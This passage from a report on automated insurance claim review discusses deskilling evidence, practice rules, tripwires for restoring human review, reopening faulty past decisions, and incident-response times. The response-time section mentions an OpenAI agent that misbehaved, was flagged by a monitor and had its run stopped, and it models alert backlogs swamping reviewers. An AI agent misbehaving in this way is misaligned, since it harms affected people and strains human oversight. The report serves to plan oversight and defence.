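Later studies haven't confirmed the decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. The doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before AI and 30.0% after its removal. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year study of 53 doctors. In examinations without AI,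 doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change.

The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't rule out a sizeable loss. Among the six experienced doctors, detection was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal, and the 95% interval includes a fall to about 23%. Less experienced doctors were also gaining experience during the study, which could have hidden some skill loss.

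Another difference between the studies, as Pedersen and colleagues explain, is that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any skill loss may therefore be temporary. The Polish situation is closer to that of an insurer whose automated checks fail suddenly, because the insurer's reviewers would have to work unaided at once. But the doctors in all these studies kept examining patients. Reviewers who moved to other work would get no practice, so they could lose more skill than these doctors.

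### Practice rules for pilots and reactor operators

Some industries require even experienced staff to have practised recently. Gan and Gan describe two American examples. An airline pilot may fly passengers only after making at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator has to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. Operators who work fewer have to complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume. All operators also take an operating test every year and practise responding to specified emergencies, on a simulator if necessary.

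The reactor rules are the better model for the insurer because they combine regular work with a test, emergency practice and a supervised return. Three landings show that a pilot has flown recently, but not much about how the pilot would handle an unusual failure, which airlines have to cover through other training and tests.

Practice rules also need someone to check whether people practise. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, because constant use of automation doesn't maintain manual skills. In 2016 government auditors found that the agency lacked a good way to determine how often pilots flew manually.

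The insurer's random holdout can give its reserve reviewers regular work. Holding out 5% of 100,000 claims a month would give each of the 35 reviewers about 143 claims. But only 1% of claims are faulty, so each reviewer would see one or two faulty claims a month. That is too few to learn from, so the insurer would have to add planted faults as drills. It should set the minimum amount of practice by how well reviewers do in the unaided test, as Gan and Gan recommend, not by hours worked.

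### What should bring review back

The insurer should choose its tripwires in advance, as it did the non-inferiority margin, and each should specify a threshold and the action to take when it is crossed. The list might look like this:

| Tripwire | Action |
|---|---|
| The cumulative-sum alarm for known errors sounds | Reviewers read the riskiest new claims while staff look for the cause |
| Reviewers find more than 45 faults in a month's holdout, when 30 is normal | Review returns for every type of claim in which faults have increased |
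| The later checks miss ten planted faults in a row | Automatic decisions stop until the checks work again |
| A wrongly refused operation causes permanent harm | A person reviews every refused operation until the cause is known |
| The reserve catches fewer than half of the faults in its unaided test | The insurer removes no more review until the reserve has retrained |

Chance alone would push the holdout's monthly fault count above 45 only about once in 20 years. If the AI system's fault rate doubled, the count would exceed 45 almost every month.

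The last tripwire concerns the insurer's ability to restore human review. Without this tripwire, the insurer could keep removing review because its error record was good, while losing that ability.

One named person should be responsible for acting on the tripwires, with a deputy for nights and holidays. That person needs the power to stop automatic decisions without asking the manager whose budget benefits from them. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that warnings achieve little when nobody has to act on them. The insurer could also have human review return automatically after a tripwire is triggered, unless the named person records a reason against it within, say, two working days.

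A reserve of 35 can review 35,000 claims in the first month, about a third of the total, so the insurer has to decide beforehand which claims to review first. Refused operations and large payments are good candidates. The insurer could delay claims that can safely wait or hire outside examiners, though it should sign a contract with them in advance. It also has to keep the old review software working, because the old review screens may no longer connect to the claims system. Microsoft found that months-old changes can be slow to undo.

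### Finding and reopening past decisions

Restoring review protects only new claims. To correct old ones, the insurer has to know which decisions a fault could have affected. For each claim, it should keep the documents the AI system read, the version of the system and its instructions, the policy wording, the result of every check, and the reason for the decision. It also needs the claimant's current address.

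Suppose the insurer discovers after six months that its AI system misreads a clause that applies to 2% of claims. If its records show which claims involved the clause, it can pick out the 12,000 affected decisions from the 600,000 made so far. Its 35 reserve reviewers could read them in about seven working days if they did nothing else. Without those records, they would have to read all 600,000, which would take 17 months.

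Reviewers should start with the decisions whose harm is still growing, such as refusals of treatment that a patient still needs. The insurer should contact the people affected without waiting for them to appeal. It should also waive any appeal deadline that has passed, since some people may learn of the decision too late to appeal, as many did in Michigan.

A drill can test the whole procedure. The insurer could announce that its automated checks had failed, switch off the reviewers' AI tools and give them a mixture of real and planted claims. At the same time, it could ask the records team to find every decision since a certain date that a fictitious fault would have affected. The named person should actually stop automatic decisions on a small group of claims, because talking through the procedure won't reveal practical problems such as an expired password.

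### Measuring the time from action to repair

Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies report how long they take to respond when an AI agent misbehaves. They divide the time into three parts: from the agent's action to an alert, from the alert to a person's review, and from the review to a repair.

They illustrate this with an incident that OpenAI disclosed. Its monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the agent's run 2.5 hours after that. Almost 90% of the total time passed after the review began, so faster alerts would have made little difference.

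At the insurer, most of the time passes before the alert. If a claimant takes six months to recognise a wrong refusal, and the insurer then takes a week to review it and two days to correct it, halving the review time saves less than four days. A single total would not show this difference between the two organisations. When the insurer reports its times, it should also include cases that are still open.

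The time to review can increase very suddenly. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that produces 5,000 alerts at a company where people review about 50 a week, as at Anthropic. Clearing the backlog would take

5,000 / 50 = 100 weeks

or almost two years. If ten new alerts arrived each week, it would take 125 weeks, and if more than 50 arrived, the backlog would never clear.

That is a warning about capacity, not a forecast, since Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers could probably work faster in an emergency. Many of the 5,000 alerts might also have the same cause. If half did, a random sample of 50 would contain about 25 of them, so reviewers could identify the main problem within a week and stop it before reading the rest. They would still have to search the remaining alerts for anything more serious.

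The insurer can use the same calculation to decide when to stop automatic decisions. If its reserve can investigate 200 alerts a week and the queue reaches 800, new alerts will wait about four weeks. The insurer should then stop the automatic decisions causing the alerts, since people can no longer respond in time.

### Have companies restored human review?

Amazon appeared to provide a clear example in March 2026. Its shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage during which customers couldn't check out. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

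In a public statement, Amazon denies reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that AI-written code caused none of them.

Internal documents suggest that Amazon planned some extra checks. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that CNBC obtained a note in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. The Financial Times saw an early version of another document that named AI-assisted changes as a factor in the incidents, and a later version that didn't mention them. But "controlled friction" could mean automated tests or slower releases as easily as human approval, so the reported sign-off rule remains disputed.

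Amazon said in February 2026 that it had introduced a different human check, mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which are the ones customers use. The change came after a December 2025 outage affected a tool that customers of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, use to track their spending. Amazon blamed the outage on badly configured permissions and rejected the Financial Times' claim that AI was responsible.

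Amazon's example shows that a large company will add human review after a failure, even one it considers minor. Amazon didn't say whether it had required such reviews before, so we can't confirm that it was restoring a check it had removed to make way for AI. It also hasn't published how long the new check took to introduce or how many faults the check has stopped.

The clearest examples of restoring human review came from governments, in the Michigan and Robodebt cases. Organisations that plan to rely on restoring review may find that it does not fix the fault. In Robodebt, the manual step that the minister added in 2017 left the averaging in place.
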